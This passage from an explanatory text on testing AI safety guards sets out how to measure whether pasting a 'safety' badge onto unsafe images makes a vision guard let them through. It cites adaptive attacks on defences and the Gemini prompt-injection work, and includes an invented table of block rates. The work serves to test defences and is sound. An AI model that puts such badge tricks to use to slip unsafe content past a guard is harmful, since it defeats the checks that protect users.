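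Several of the image defences described earlier have had only weak tests against attackers who know the defence. JRS-Rem's developers did run such a test, and the attack had little success, but a developer's own attempt is limited evidence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so running a standard "adaptive" attack program is not a sufficient test either.

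A convincing test gives the attacker the design of the defence, ample computing power and time to revise failed attempts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google tailored attacks to each defence to avoid relying on secrecy. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily attack. They manually checked the attacks that appeared to succeed, because an automatic judge can mark an attack as successful when the defence has held.

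### What would a sound test of inserted symbols look like?

No published experiment on safety symbols meets these standards and also isolates the effect of the symbol. A suitable test could use both unsafe and harmless images and give the guard three versions of each image: the original, a copy with a neutral symbol, and a copy with the safety symbol. The evaluator should paste the symbols onto finished images so that nothing else changes.

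The neutral symbol has to match the safety symbol in size, position, contrast and amount of writing, so that it covers the same part of the picture and stands out equally. Several neutral symbols are better than one, in case one happens to have associations of its own. The test then gives six block rates, as in this invented example:

| Block rate | No symbol | Neutral symbol | Safety symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
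| Unsafe images | 80% | 76% | 56% |
| Harmless images | 10% | 9% | 4% |

The safety symbol lowers the block rate for unsafe images by 24 points. A neutral symbol lowers it by 4, so the other 20 come from this particular symbol. Without the neutral symbol for comparison, the evaluator would attribute all 24 points to the safety symbol's apparent meaning.

The symbol has mainly made the guard more lenient towards all images that carry it, both unsafe and harmless. With the formulas used earlier for refusals, the guard's separation between unsafe and harmless images falls only slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9, while its threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A stricter cut-off for images with the symbol might therefore recover much of the loss. If the guard had still blocked 10% of the harmless images, separation would have fallen to 1.4, and changing the cut-off would have helped less.

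Because every image appears in each version, the evaluator can also count how many verdicts change in each direction. Suppose 30 of 200 unsafe images are blocked with the neutral symbol but pass with the safety symbol, and 6 do the reverse. The safety symbol then produces a net increase in the pass rate of (30 − 6)/200, or 12 percentage points. If the choice of symbol made no difference, changes in both directions should be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. Counting only the 30 would overstate the effect, since some verdicts change by chance.

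Running the unchanged images twice shows how common such chance changes are. In their study of blank images, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 15 settings. Between runs, the shift in the refusal threshold changed by at most 0.05 in 14 settings and by 0.08 in the other.

A guard that never receives the image would appear perfectly resistant to symbols. Comparing its block rates for unsafe and harmless images without symbols can reveal this problem. If the rates are the same, the guard isn't judging the pictures, and the rest of the test can't show whether it resists symbols.

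An unchanged verdict also doesn't show whether the guard detected the badge. If the guard can answer questions, the evaluator can ask separately what symbol the picture contains. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used a similar approach for hazards. They also replaced the safety question with a request to describe the picture, and found that one of their three models still leaned towards "unsafe" for 21 of the unsafe pictures. They then tried the requests with no picture and with a plain grey one, to find verdicts that didn't depend on the picture's content.

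When the guard protects a vision-language model, the evaluator should keep the written request the same in all versions. The evaluator should also record the guard's blocks, the model's refusals and the harmful answers separately, because a badge could affect the guard but not the model, or the reverse.

An adaptive version of the test lets the attacker search for the most effective symbol. The search and the final measurement should use different sets of images, because the best of 50 symbols on a small set may rank first by luck. The neutral symbols need the same search, with the same number of attempts. Otherwise the test would compare the best of 50 badges with an arbitrary logo, and the badge could do better than the logo even if its meaning had no effect.
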